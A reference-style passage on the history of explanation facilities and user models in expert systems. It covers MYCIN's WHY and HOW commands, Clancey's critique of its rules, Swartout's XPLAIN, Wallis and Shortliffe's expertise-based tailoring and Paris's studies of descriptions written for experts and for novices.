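# User models and explanation in expert systems: why systems that explain their reasoning need a model of the person asking

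## Expert systems, explanations and user models

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice in a narrow field by applying knowledge from human experts, usually in the form of if-then rules. Researchers built the best-known examples in the 1970s and 1980s. Many of these programs had an explanation facility, a part that answers questions about the system's advice or reasoning. Most explanation facilities gave everyone the same answer. In 1988 the computer scientists Robert Kass and Tim Finin argued that this was a mistake wherever users differ in what they know or want. They argued that a system with such varied users needs a user model, which is a set of explicit assumptions about the person using it. Researchers who try to make machine-learning systems and language models understandable now face the same problem.

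### How an expert system reaches its advice

Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, required an expert system to solve complex problems at an expert's level, to be understandable to people, and to let its builders add new knowledge easily. Their system, MYCIN, advised physicians on treating infections. Like most expert systems, it had two main parts. The knowledge base held the system's knowledge of its subject, and the inference engine was a general procedure that applied this knowledge to each case.

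Keeping the expert's knowledge in separate rules makes explanation possible. In a conventional program, that knowledge is mixed into the steps of a procedure. Davis and King's *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI* attributes much of MYCIN's ability to explain itself to this separation, because the program can look up its own rules and display them.

An if-then rule consists of one or more conditions and a conclusion that follows when the conditions hold. Take an invented system that advises on damp walls in houses. It has four rules:

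- **Rule 1.** If the cause of the damp is condensation, and the room has no extractor fan, then advise fitting a fan.
- **Rule 2.** If the damp patch starts at the floor, and a band of salt runs along its upper edge, then the cause is rising damp.
- **Rule 3.** If the wall surface is colder than the dew point of the air in the room, then the cause is condensation.
- **Rule 4.** If the air is at 20 °C or warmer, its relative humidity is 60% or higher, and the wall surface is below 12 °C, then the wall surface is colder than the dew point.

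(The dew point is the temperature at which cooling air starts to shed its water vapour as droplets.)

An inference engine can run such rules in either direction. Forward chaining starts from the known facts and draws whatever conclusions follow. MYCIN mainly used backward chaining, which starts from a goal. According to van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, the system retrieves every rule whose conclusion bears on the goal and checks each rule's conditions. If a condition depends on something unknown, finding it out becomes a subgoal, and the system looks for rules that bear on that. It asks the user only when the rules cannot supply the answer.

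In the damp system the goal is a piece of advice, and only rule 1 concludes one. Its first condition concerns the cause of the damp, which is unknown, so finding the cause becomes a subgoal. Rules 2 and 3 can each establish a cause. Rule 2 depends on where the patch starts and whether there is salt. No rule concludes either of these, so the system asks the user. The patch starts at the floor, but there is no salt, so rule 2 fails. Rule 3 depends on the dew point, which leads to rule 4, and rule 4 needs three measurements that only the user can supply. The user enters an air temperature of 20 °C, a humidity of 65% and a wall temperature of 11 °C. Rule 4 now succeeds, and then rule 3 does. The remaining condition of rule 1 concerns a fan, so the system asks whether there is one. The user answers no, and the system advises fitting one.

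The record of which rules a system used, in order, is its rule trace. Here it comes to four lines:

1. Rule 2 failed: no band of salt.
2. Rule 4 succeeded: air 20 °C, humidity 65%, wall 11 °C, so the wall is colder than the dew point.
3. Rule 3 succeeded: the cause is condensation.
4. Rule 1 succeeded: no extractor fan, so advise fitting one.

An explanation facility can replay these lines when a user asks how the system reached its advice. When a user asks why the system posed a question, the facility can show the rule that the answer would help to settle.

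### One trace, three readers

Suppose the advice is wrong, and rain from a cracked gutter is soaking through the wall. The trace is nearly ideal for the programmer. It shows that the system diagnosed condensation using rule 3, which tests only temperature, and the programmer can quickly confirm that none of the rules about the cause mentions rain. The rule numbers, the readings and the failed rule all help to locate the gap.

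The same four lines are less useful to a building surveyor. Anyone who measures damp professionally already knows Rule 4, and the rule numbers mean nothing to them. The surveyor has to decide whether to trust the diagnosis, and for that needs only one sentence saying that the wall is about two degrees below the dew point, that there are no salts, and that the system did not consider rain.

The trace is less useful to the tenant who lives in the room. A definition would help if "dew point" is unfamiliar, but the bigger problem is that the trace doesn't explain why a fan should dry a wall. Showers and cooking put water vapour into the air, and it condenses on the cold wall unless a fan removes it first. The rules leave this out because the system can reach the right advice without it. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, found the same problem in MYCIN,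 whose rules often left out causes that experts know and that a novice may need in order to understand a decision. The tenant may also have a different question, such as whether opening a window every morning would work as well as a fan that the landlord refuses to pay for.

Explanation facilities had several purposes from early on. In *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) expected them to make a program more acceptable to both experts in the field and non-experts seeking advice, and to help the non-experts learn from it. Wallis and Shortliffe listed four functions: finding errors during development, assuring users that the reasoning is logical, persuading them that unexpected advice is appropriate, and teaching them what they do not know. The four-line trace works well for finding errors but hardly teaches users anything.

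Making the trace longer does not help much. A paragraph on water vapour would help the tenant, but it would waste the surveyor's time and make it harder for the programmer to find the relevant line. So the program seems to need some information about who is asking. The rest of this reference examines whether it does, since one well-written explanation might be enough for everyone, or a short one that the user can query further. If a system does need a model of the person asking, there is also the question of whether it can get one accurate enough to improve its explanations rather than make them worse.

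### What counts as a user model

Researchers used the term "user model" loosely, for anything from a single number rating a person's expertise to a large store of facts about each user. *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations* (Kass and Finin, 1988) adopted a definition by Wolfgang Wahlster and Alfred Kobsa, who were writing about programs that converse in ordinary language. For them, a user model is a store of knowledge in which such a program keeps "explicit assumptions" about anything in the user that could affect how it should conduct the conversation. *The Role of User Models in Cooperative Interactive Systems* (Kass and Finin, 1989) reworded the definition to cover any interactive system.

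An explicit user model keeps a program's assumptions about its users as data in a separate part of the program, where other parts can consult them, reason about them and change them. Every program makes some assumptions about its users, if only because its designer had somebody in mind. Kass and Finin remark in *Modeling the User in Natural Language Systems* that in this sense even a FORTRAN compiler has an implicit model of the programmer. The damp system also has an implicit model, since whoever wrote rule 4 assumed that the user owns a humidity meter.

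The word "assumptions" also matters, because facts about a user do not by themselves make a user model. In *Distinguishing User Models from Discourse Models*, Wahlster imagines a company database that lists a bonus of 40 for a Mr Jones. If Jones asks for his bonus, the system answers "40". Wahlster would not say that this answer rested on a user model, even though the system used information about its user. The same lookup would answer anyone else who asked about Jones. Wahlster also imagines a geography tutor whose student says that San Francisco is the capital of California. The tutor's user model now contains the assumption that the student believes this. Once the tutor has corrected the student, that entry must be deleted, and when the tutor names Sacramento, a new one must be added. Wahlster therefore counts deleting entries and keeping them consistent among the basic functions of the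 software that maintains a user model.

### What a model holds, and about whom

Kass and Finin sort the contents of a user model into goals and plans, capabilities, attitudes (including preferences), and knowledge or beliefs. A goal is a state the user wants to bring about, and a plan is a sequence of steps expected to lead there. In the damp example, the tenant's goal is a dry wall at little cost, and the plan might be to repaint it. The tenant may be unable to measure humidity, may dislike the noise of a fan at night, and may believe that the water comes up from the ground. Knowledge and beliefs are grouped together because a program can compare what users think only with its own stored information, not with the truth.

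The right answer to even a simple question can depend on the asker's goals. In one of Kass and Finin's examples, a student asks a course advisor whether Professor Smith is teaching Expert Systems next semester. Smith is not. If the student wants to take that course with Smith, the advisor should add that Smith will teach it next year. If the student wants the course and any teacher will do, the advisor should mention that Professor Jones is teaching it. If the student just wants to study with Smith, the advisor should say which other course Smith is teaching.

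User models also differ in how many people they cover. A generic model applies one set of assumptions to every user and is often not written down anywhere. An individual model holds assumptions about one person. A stereotype falls between the two. It is a ready-made model for a class of people, and the system applies it to anyone it judges to belong to that class.

Kobsa (1993), in *User Modeling*, divides the construction of stereotypes into three tasks, using a database of hospital statistics on cancer patients as his example. The developer first identifies subgroups of users who probably share relevant characteristics. In the example, these are medical professionals, scientists and statisticians, and within these, doctors, nurses, hospital managers and so on. The developer then identifies signs by which a computer could recognise a member of each group, such as the terms people use or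 the kind of statistics they request. Finally, the developer writes down what the system should assume about each group, usually in a hierarchy, so that doctors and nurses automatically inherit the assumptions about medical professionals.

A stereotype lets the system assume a great deal about a user after very little conversation, but some of those assumptions will be wrong. Many systems simply classed users as beginner, intermediate or expert. Kobsa doubted that the evidence supported these levels, citing a 1987 study by Sutcliffe and Old in which people's familiarity with operating-system commands came in clusters of related knowledge instead. Kass and Finin make a similar point with the example of a computer user who is a novice in one text editor and an expert in another. The usual remedy is to start an individual model from the stereotype, then override it with anything the system learns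 about the actual person.

### Asking, assuming and inferring

The contents of a user model have to come from somewhere. The system can ask users about themselves. Its designer can supply assumptions in advance, as with generic models and stereotypes. Or the system can infer what it needs from what the user says and does, without asking about the user's knowledge, which is implicit acquisition. (The result is still an explicit user model, since the inferences end up as stored entries.)

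A user's questions can reveal a lot about what they believe and know. Someone who asks "Who was the 39th president?" evidently believes that there was a 39th president, and Kass and Finin point out that a system can add this belief to its model. A tenant who asks whether the wall is below the dew point is probably familiar with the term, but may have copied it from a leaflet. Most entries in a user model are guesses of this sort, and the system may have to withdraw them later.

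### Overlay models

For recording what a user knows, the simplest device is the overlay model. It marks which parts of the system's own knowledge the user is thought to share, as if the designer had laid a transparent sheet over the knowledge base and ticked items on it. Two overlays for the damp system might look like this:

| Item in the knowledge base | Surveyor | Tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor fan | known | known |
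| Relative humidity | known | known |
| Dew point | known | not known |
| Rule 3 (a wall below the dew point means condensation) | known | not known |

An explanation facility could use these marks to skip rule 3 for the surveyor. For the tenant, it could state the rule in full and replace "dew point" with a phrase about walls cold enough to draw water out of the air. Researchers call such changes to an explanation's content, form or wording "tailoring".

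Overlay models are easy to build and, according to Kass and Finin, can be very effective. Kass and Finin also call the assumption behind them "quite wrong". An overlay treats the user's knowledge as a subset of the system's, but people also believe things that the system does not contain, and they organise what they know in their own ways. The table has no row for the tenant's belief that fresh paint will seal the damp out, so the system cannot record it, even though it may be what the explanation should address. A perturbation model allows for such cases by starting from the system's knowledge and adding the points where the user's beliefs differ from it. Several tutoring programs for novice programmers did something similar with a "bug library", a collection of likely student mistakes.

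### Where user modelling came from

The idea of a user model began outside expert systems. Kobsa and Wahlster (1988), in their *Preface* to a journal issue on user models, look for its origins in programs that held conversations. Bertram Bruce and Charles Schmidt argued in the mid-1970s that understanding what people say requires a model of their beliefs. In 1976 Hayes and Rosner imagined a program that would play a curious party guest and build a picture of whomever it talked to. From 1978 James Allen, Philip Cohen and Raymond Perrault published work on dialogue that treated utterances as actions with intentions behind them. In 1979 Elaine Rich described GRUNDY, a program that recommended books. It asked new users to describe themselves in a few words and used the answers to choose among stereotypes.

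Teaching programs needed a model for a different reason, which was to work out what the student had not yet grasped. William Clancey's GUIDON, from the end of the 1970s, taught medical diagnosis from MYCIN's rules. It rated each student as beginner, advanced, practitioner or expert, and inferred what the student knew by comparing the student's behaviour on a case with what MYCIN would have done.

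## Explanations from rule traces and what they left out, 1974–1983

MYCIN's explanation facility grew out of RULE, a debugging command Edward Shortliffe had added to display the rule the program was working on. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by MYCIN's builders, the rule at first appeared in LISP, the language MYCIN was written in. At their weekly meetings, the builders realised that the same rule in English would give a physician a partial reason for the question MYCIN had just asked, so they wrote a translator. When the first journal article on MYCIN came out in 1973, the translated rule was the only explanation the program could give.

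That year Anthony Gorry of MIT published an essay that greatly influenced the group. Gorry had worked on a program that made good decisions about acute kidney failure, and he argued that a more useful successor would have to explain its actions in terms a physician could understand. Explanation became a major focus of the MYCIN project for the next two years. Randall Davis, who had joined by then, turned RULE into a command called WHY and added another called HOW. This work was the start of TEIRESIAS, his thesis program, which also helped experts find and correct mistakes in MYCIN's rules.

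### How WHY and HOW worked

Both commands depended on two earlier design choices. The first was the form of the rules, which MYCIN's builders wrote entirely from a library of 60 basic functions, each with a fill-in-the-blank English template. Scott, Clancey and colleagues point out in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that this meant nobody had to write a description of each new rule.

The other was the history tree, a rule trace arranged by goal. Each node held one goal, the question MYCIN had asked or the rules it had tried to reach that goal, and whether each rule had succeeded. MYCIN attached each subgoal below the goal that produced it. It answered WHY by moving up this tree and HOW by moving back down.

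In one consultation, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. MYCIN restates this as a full question, asking why it matters where the patient caught the infection. It then names the goal one level up, which is to find the category of the organism, and displays rule 37, which links the two. The display separates the conditions that MYCIN has already established from the one that is still open. The established conditions are that the organism is Gram-negative (the result of a staining test), is rod-shaped, and can grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (a certainty factor of 0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. A certainty factor shows how strongly a rule's conditions support its conclusion, and a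 factor of 1 means that the conclusion is definite.

The physician types WHY again, and MYCIN moves up a level. It displays rule 3, which uses the category to help identify the organism. More WHYs would lead up to the top goal of the consultation. Instead the physician types HOW 1.3, the number of the line about oxygen. MYCIN replies that rule 27 gave evidence of 0.8 that the organism can grow with or without oxygen and 0.2 that it grows only without it. When the physician asks HOW about the stain, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

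MYCIN restates each WHY because the word is ambiguous. A user might mean "why did you ask that instead of something else?" or "why are you asking it now?" Davis's chapter *Explanation* (1980) acknowledges that these are reasonable questions that the explanation facility could not answer.

Climbing one rule at a time is slow, and some of the steps are trivial. Davis therefore let users add a number to WHY to get a summary. The program measures the length of each step as −log(CF), where CF is the rule's certainty factor. A rule that is true by definition has a factor of 1 and a length of 0. Weaker rules count as longer steps. With natural logarithms, a factor of 0.9 gives a length of 0.11 and a factor of 0.3 gives 1.20. The program then scales the whole path from the current question to the top goal to a total length of 10, and "WHY 4" covers four-tenths of it in a single answer. In Davis's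 example, MYCIN's question is whether the laboratory found the organism in significant numbers. The summary compresses three rules into one sentence, which explains that the program will use the answer to decide which organisms the treatment should cover. A user who finds the jump too big can type EXPLAIN to see the intermediate steps.

Davis knew that this measure was crude. Two rules with the same certainty factor count as equally informative, even if the user has known one for years and has never heard of the other. He saw the number as a setting for the user to adjust. In practice hardly anyone adjusted it, which Wallis and Shortliffe attributed to users having to ask for the summary specifically. They would have preferred a system that could determine when a summary was appropriate.

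The facility's considerable strength was that it described what MYCIN had actually done. Davis put accuracy first in his design goals, ahead of comprehensibility, and wrote of resisting the temptation to "dress things up just a bit". But the facility could explain only reasoning encoded in rules. Much of MYCIN's procedure for choosing the smallest effective set of drugs was in ordinary LISP code, which WHY and HOW could not inspect.

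### What physicians asked for

MYCIN's builders assumed early on that physicians would want explanations. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, tested this assumption with a questionnaire completed by 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local doctors, none of whom took the course. Nearly half of the 146 had no experience with computers. (The builders' history gives the number surveyed as 200.)

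The physicians rated 15 possible demands on a computer consultant, on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions to physicians ranked first, with a mean of 1.42. Being portable and available at any time ranked second, at 1.14. Never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked next to last, at −0.45. The ratings hardly differed between academics and private practitioners, or between those who knew computers and those who did not.

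The survey is decent evidence that doctors around Stanford thought explanation mattered, though most had never used the systems they were rating, and Teach and Shortliffe were careful about generalising to the whole country. It is much weaker evidence that systems need user models. Teach and Shortliffe recommended that a system adapt its explanations to the user's needs and background knowledge, but this was their own judgement, since none of the 15 items covered it.

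MYCIN's explanations had two separate faults. The rules lacked much of the knowledge that a good explanation would need, and the system did not adapt its explanations to the person asking.

### The knowledge missing from the rules

The first fault became obvious when William Clancey built GUIDON, the program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He had expected the job to be straightforward. The rules came from experts, and MYCIN could already display them in English. As Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, recalls, it was surprising how little the explanation facility could do for a student. He concluded that the rules left out three kinds of knowledge, which he called support, structure and strategy. Rule 535, which he calls the alcoholic rule, lacks all of them. It has five conditions:

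1. The infection that needs treatment is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five hold, there is some evidence that the cause is *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

Support is the reason a rule's conclusion follows from its conditions. Alcoholics are liable to breathe bacteria into their lungs with secretions from the mouth and throat, and alcoholism also weakens the body's defences. The rule linking alcoholism to meningitis includes none of this, so when a student asks what drinking has to do with meningitis, the system can only repeat the rule.

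Structure is the way the concepts in the rules relate to one another. For example, meningitis is a kind of infection, and alcoholism and steroid treatment are among the conditions that leave a patient open to infection. MYCIN stored few such relations, and its knowledge base never stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Leaving out these relations could mislead people. The fourth condition tests the patient's age because the rule's author assumed that children are not alcoholics, so there would be no point in asking about alcoholism. But the test looks exactly like the medical conditions around it, so a student could easily suppose that something about this infection changes at 17.

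Strategy is the plan behind the order of the work. The first three conditions appear in that order because the author wanted MYCIN to establish the general kind of infection before looking for particular organisms. The order makes no logical difference, but MYCIN takes the conditions one by one, so the order determines what it investigates first. Other parts of the sequence are arbitrary. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, and it considers alcoholism before steroids only because the steroid rule, number 543, comes later. A student learning how to approach a case could not tell the deliberate ordering from the accidental one, and MYCIN did not record the difference.

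These omissions were understandable. MYCIN diagnosed well without the missing knowledge, and Clancey found that physicians often could not justify the rules they followed, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. An expert who has made the same inference hundreds of times no longer goes through the steps. Clancey and his colleagues spent many hours with the original rule authors recovering those steps when they rebuilt MYCIN's knowledge as NEOMYCIN, a new system that kept the strategy separate from the medical facts.

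Clancey (1982) observed in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that most of the difficulties of tutoring also come up when a system explains itself to any naive user.

### XPLAIN and the reasons behind a program

William Swartout found the same fault in a program at MIT, the Digitalis Therapy Advisor. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but too much is poisonous, and the right dose varies a lot between patients. In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud while he tried to answer them. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) reports that some users asked how the program had calculated a figure. Its explanation facility could have told them, since it worked by translating the program's code into English. Others asked for a justification, such as why the program recommended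 a temporary cut in the dose. The facility could not answer, because the programmer had known the reason but had not needed to include it in the code. Swartout compares this to baking a cake successfully without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder.

His solution, XPLAIN, was to have another program write the adviser and keep a record of its reasons as it went. This automatic programmer, which Swartout called the writer, draws on two stores of knowledge. The domain model contains facts about causes. For example, a low level of potassium in the blood makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over its pacemaking, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. A high level of calcium can do the same, and so can too much digitalis. The domain principles are general methods for getting things done. The principle for anticipating drug toxicity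 has three parts:

- **Goal:** anticipate the toxicity of a drug.
- **Rationale:** some finding in the patient causes a dangerous condition that too much of the drug also causes.
- **Method:** if the patient has the finding, reduce the dose; otherwise maintain it.

The writer starts from the goal of administering digitalis and breaks it into smaller goals. When it reaches the goal of anticipating toxicity, it selects this principle, searches the domain model for anything that fits the rationale, and finds low potassium and high calcium. It makes a copy of the method for each, filling in the finding and the drug. It then breaks down the steps in each copy, such as detecting low potassium and reducing the dose, until every step is an operation built into the system. The finished tree of goals, which Swartout called the refinement structure, records which principle produced each step.

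This made the explanations much better. When a user asked the old adviser why it requested the calcium level, it replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. When asked the same kind of question about potassium, XPLAIN first gives the goal, which is to anticipate toxicity. It then explains that low potassium can lead to fibrillation and that digitalis acts on the heart in the same way, and finally gives the method, which is to reduce the dose if potassium is low. If the user then asks about calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer that refers back to potassium, because it keeps track of which causes it has explained.

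XPLAIN also dealt with the opposite problem, telling people too much. The old facility translated every line of code, so it told physicians about bookkeeping steps, such as adding myxedema (a thyroid disorder) to the "reasons of reduction" and removing it from another list. In XPLAIN, marks on the steps of a method separate medical reasoning from implementation details, in effect sorting the code by the class of user likely to care about it. The explanation routines leave out the implementation details when the reader is a medical user.

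XPLAIN generated major portions of the digitalis adviser, but not all of it, and using it in a new medical field would have required a new domain model and new principles. Still, it showed that a program could justify its advice as well as report it. Swartout and his colleagues later developed the idea into a framework called Explainable Expert Systems.

### The missing audience

The marks in XPLAIN's methods are a very small user model. They allow for medical users as a group but do not distinguish among them, so a first-year student and a heart specialist would get the same paragraph about potassium. Swartout's trials had also turned up a kind of question that he left aside. One user, asked whether the patient's "renal function" was stable, did not know whether that included kidneys that were abnormal but no longer changing, which it did. More domain principles would not have helped this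 user, who needed an explanation of one phrase that others might have understood at once.

MYCIN's advice on carbenicillin helps separate the two faults because it had both. For serious infections with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, MYCIN had a rule for prescribing the antibiotic carbenicillin together with a second drug, an aminoglycoside. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) pointed out that the rule omits the reason for combining them, which is that each drug makes the other more effective (synergy). A physician who asked about the combination would therefore see the rule but not the reason for it.

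Adding a sentence about synergism to the rule would have supplied the missing knowledge, but, like the paragraph on water vapour for the damp wall, it would have helped some readers and wasted the time of others. A physician whose patient is allergic to penicillins, which include carbenicillin, would probably want to know whether another drug could replace it, and the new sentence would not answer that. MYCIN's builders admit in *Major Lessons from This Work* that the program had no model of the user and could not distinguish a student's question from a physician's. They add in their history that some simple questions to MYCIN could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew, what information was available about the patient and the earlier conversation. The program could therefore misinterpret a question before it began to choose an answer.

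Adding knowledge to an expert system can make it harder to choose how much to explain. One of Clancey's examples is the rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. Each step in that account can be explained in finer detail, down to the theory of chemical bonds. MYCIN never had to decide where to stop, since it had only the rule to show. A program that stored the whole chain would have to decide every time. Its medical knowledge would not be enough because, according to Clancey, the decision depends on the purpose of the explanation and on what the listener already knows.

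Clancey's own attempt at a repair has the same gap. He wrote a demonstration program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating each to the usual course of an infection. For the alcoholic rule, the explanation is that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and leaves the patient susceptible to infection. This is much better than the bare rule, but the reader still has to know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat, and that the blood carries it from the lungs to the membranes around the brain. Clancey left readers to fill in such steps from their knowledge of how the body works. That is reasonable if they are physicians, but the program had no way to find out whether they were.

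TEIRESIAS adjusted one kind of answer to its audience. When an expert was tracking down a mistake, its reply to HOW included rules that had failed as well as rules that had succeeded. In ordinary consultations, it left out the failed rules because most users would have no use for them. The program gave the fuller answer because the user had told it that MYCIN's diagnosis was wrong and had chosen to look for the error, not because it had inferred what the user needed. Otherwise, Davis hoped that the same display would teach students, reassure experienced users and help experts find gaps.

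A user model alone would not have fixed MYCIN's explanations either. With a perfect record of what each student knew, MYCIN could have established that a particular student had never heard of synergism, but it would have had nothing to tell them about it. To explain the carbenicillin rule properly, a system needed both the missing reason for the rule and some idea of who was asking. Jerry Wallis began to work on both together in 1980, in a prototype that combined chains of causes with a rating of the user's expertise.

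## The first systems that fitted explanations to the asker, 1980–1988

A system that has information about the person asking still needs a way to select what to change in its answer. The systems of the 1980s changed the amount of detail, the kind of content, or the reasons they gave for their advice.

### How much detail to give

Wallis and Shortliffe stored medical knowledge as a network of causes and effects. They scored each concept in it for complexity, meaning how hard it is to understand, and importance, meaning how much an explanation needs it. They kept the scores separate because difficult concepts are not always essential. For example, biochemical detail adds little to an understanding of hormone disorders, but equally difficult detail is essential for understanding the glycogen storage diseases, in which the body cannot handle its sugar reserves properly.

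The user model consists of two numbers. Users set the first, EXPERTISE, themselves, on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is an expert. The second, DETAIL, is the most complex level the explanation should reach. It starts at EXPERTISE plus 2 and rises by another 2 when the user asks for more detail. To explain how one thing causes another, the program takes the chain of causes between them and applies four rules:

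1. Always mention the two ends of the chain.
2. Mention any concept whose complexity lies between EXPERTISE and DETAIL, including the limits themselves.
3. Mention any other concept whose importance is at least 2 points above EXPERTISE.
4. Skip the rest and bridge the gaps. If A causes B and B causes C, but B does not qualify, state that A leads to C.

The lower limit leaves out what the user probably finds obvious, and the upper limit leaves out what would be too much.

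Wallis and Shortliffe's main example is about kidney stones. The parathyroid glands regulate calcium in the blood, and overactive glands (hyperparathyroidism) can cause kidney stones. The table gives the causal chain, the scores, and the concepts that the program mentions at three ranges of EXPERTISE and DETAIL. Cyclic AMP is a molecule that carries signals inside cells, osteoclasts are cells that break down bone, and hypercalcaemia is too much calcium in the blood.

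| Concept | Complexity | Importance | Range 3–5 | Range 3–7 | Range 7–9 (narrower question) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparathyroidism | 3 | 8 | end of chain | end of chain | end of chain |
| Raised cyclic AMP | 9 | 1 | skipped | skipped | mentioned |
| Increased osteoclast activity | 8 | 1 | skipped | skipped | mentioned |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | skipped | mentioned | end of chain |
| Hypercalcaemia | 3 | 8 | mentioned | mentioned | not in question |
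| Increased calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | skipped | mentioned | not in question |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | skipped | skipped | not in question |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | end of chain | end of chain | not in question |

A user with an EXPERTISE of 3 asks how hyperparathyroidism causes kidney stones. The complexity range is 3–5, and hypercalcaemia is the only intermediate concept within it. Calcium-based stones, at 2, are too simple to mention, and the other intermediate concepts are too complex. The answer therefore has two steps: hyperparathyroidism causes hypercalcaemia, and hypercalcaemia causes kidney stones.

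The user asks for more detail, which widens the range to 3–7 and adds bone breakdown (6) and calcium in the urine (7). The answer now has four steps: hyperparathyroidism increases bone breakdown, this raises calcium in the blood, the extra calcium reaches the urine, and stones form.

The user then raises EXPERTISE to 7 and asks, more narrowly, how hyperparathyroidism increases bone breakdown. At 7–9, the program includes cyclic AMP and osteoclasts, which it had skipped before. Bone breakdown has a complexity of only 6, but the program keeps it because it is now one end of the chain.

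The importance score makes a difference when a user with an EXPERTISE of 6 asks the original question. Hypercalcaemia has a complexity of 3, below the range of 6–8 for this user, but the program keeps it because its importance of 8 is exactly 2 points above the user's EXPERTISE.

Wallis and Shortliffe do not show the answer to that question at an EXPERTISE of 7, but their rules determine it. Hypercalcaemia drops out because its importance is now only 1 point higher, and bone breakdown drops out too. The program would go straight from osteoclast activity to calcium in the urine. A specialist could easily fill in the missing steps, but someone who had overrated their own expertise would lose the two steps needed to understand the others.

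Rules have complexity scores too, because two simple ideas can have a complicated connection. When the connection is too complex for the user, the program adds a short explanation that its builders wrote in advance. Bilirubin, for example, is a product of broken-down red blood cells, so a doctor who finds raised levels of it in the fluid around a fetus may infer that the fetus's red cells are breaking down. If the user asks why, the program explains, from cause to effect, that the breakdown puts bilirubin into the fetus's blood and that it then passes into the fluid. The program also lists other possible sources, such as the mother's blood entering the fluid after an injury or an earlier test, to show why the inference is uncertain.

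The prototype could also hold back parts of an explanation until the user asked for more detail. For a patient with high blood calcium who has spent a long time in bed and may have cancer, it first names immobility and cancer as the likely causes. If the user asks for more, it explains that both break down bone, immobility through the osteoclasts and cancer by invading the bone itself.

The obvious weakness is the single EXPERTISE number, which implies that anyone who understands cyclic AMP also knows everything simpler. Wallis and Shortliffe suggested separate ratings for different areas of medicine, and thought that a system should correct its model when a user asks about something it had marked as known. Their experiments, however, focused on producing a suitable explanation for a given rating. They illustrated the results with sample dialogues and reported no trial with physicians or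 students.

BLAH, a program J. L. Weiner described in 1980, avoided the problem of a single scale by leaving out particular items the user already knew. It then broke a complicated explanation into smaller ones, joined them with linking phrases and turned the result into English. Weiner took the rules for this from studies of how people explain their decisions, choices and plans to one another. For instance, when BLAH compared two alternatives, it gave the differences before the similarities, as people tend to do. According to Wallis and Shortliffe, BLAH could also sum up a whole chain of reasoning in one statement, whereas MYCIN usually explained one rule at a time.

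Removing items individually allows for a user who knows something difficult but not something easy. It requires a much larger user model, though, because the model has to cover each item and not just the user's general level.

### Parts and processes

Both programs started from one chain of reasoning and varied how much of it they showed. Cécile Paris, a doctoral student at Columbia University, asked whether more than the amount of detail should change. For *The Use of Explicit User Models in Text Generation* (1987), she studied published descriptions of devices such as telephones, lamps and transformers.

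Her texts for knowledgeable readers came from two adult encyclopedias, *Britannica* and *Collier's*, and a Chevrolet repair manual for professional mechanics. Her texts for novices came from junior encyclopedias, high-school textbooks and a car manual for beginners. She studied about 15 descriptions from each encyclopedia and textbook and a few from the manuals, comparing descriptions of the same device where she could. To find out how the writers had organised their descriptions, she labelled each clause by its function, such as listing parts, giving a property or linking a cause to an effect.

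Most of the descriptions for adults and mechanics went through the device part by part, while those for young readers and beginners mainly followed the process that makes it work. *Collier's* describes a household lamp as a coiled tungsten filament, a glass bulb that keeps air out and inert gases in, and a base that holds the lamp and connects it to the supply. *The New Book of Knowledge*, for children, leaves out the base and explains that a thread inside the lamp gets so hot that it glows.

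The children's texts differed from the adult ones in content as well as length. *Collier's* states in a single clause that the diaphragm's vibration varies the resistance of the carbon granules in a telephone's transmitter. *Britannica Junior* explains over several sentences that sound waves push the diaphragm inward, which packs the granules together and lets more current through. Then the diaphragm springs back, the granules loosen, and the current weakens. Beginners therefore get a longer chain of causes from *Britannica Junior* than adults get from *Collier's*, while the kidney-stone program gave its least expert user the shortest chain. But *Britannica Junior* omits the telephone's housing, which *Collier's* describes as available in black or coloured plastic.

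Paris turned both patterns into strategies that a program could follow. The parts-based strategy, which her supervisor Kathleen McKeown had identified in earlier work, is called the constituency schema. It has four steps, of which the first and last are optional:

1. State what kind of thing the device is.
2. List its parts.
3. Describe each part in turn.
4. Add further properties of the whole device.

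No existing scheme fitted the children's texts. Labelling their clauses produced mostly one cause and effect after another, which doesn't help a program choose among the many causal links in its knowledge base. Paris therefore wrote the process-based strategy, the process trace, as instructions for finding a way through those links. The program first identifies the main path, the sequence of events from the start of the device's operation to its result. It then describes the events in order, and can add the properties of a part it has just mentioned, an important side effect, or the smaller steps within an event.

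She attributed the two patterns to differences in what their readers know. Experts can infer how the device works from a list of its parts, so they don't need an account of the process. Beginners do need one, because they can't make that inference.

### Knowledge, age or purpose

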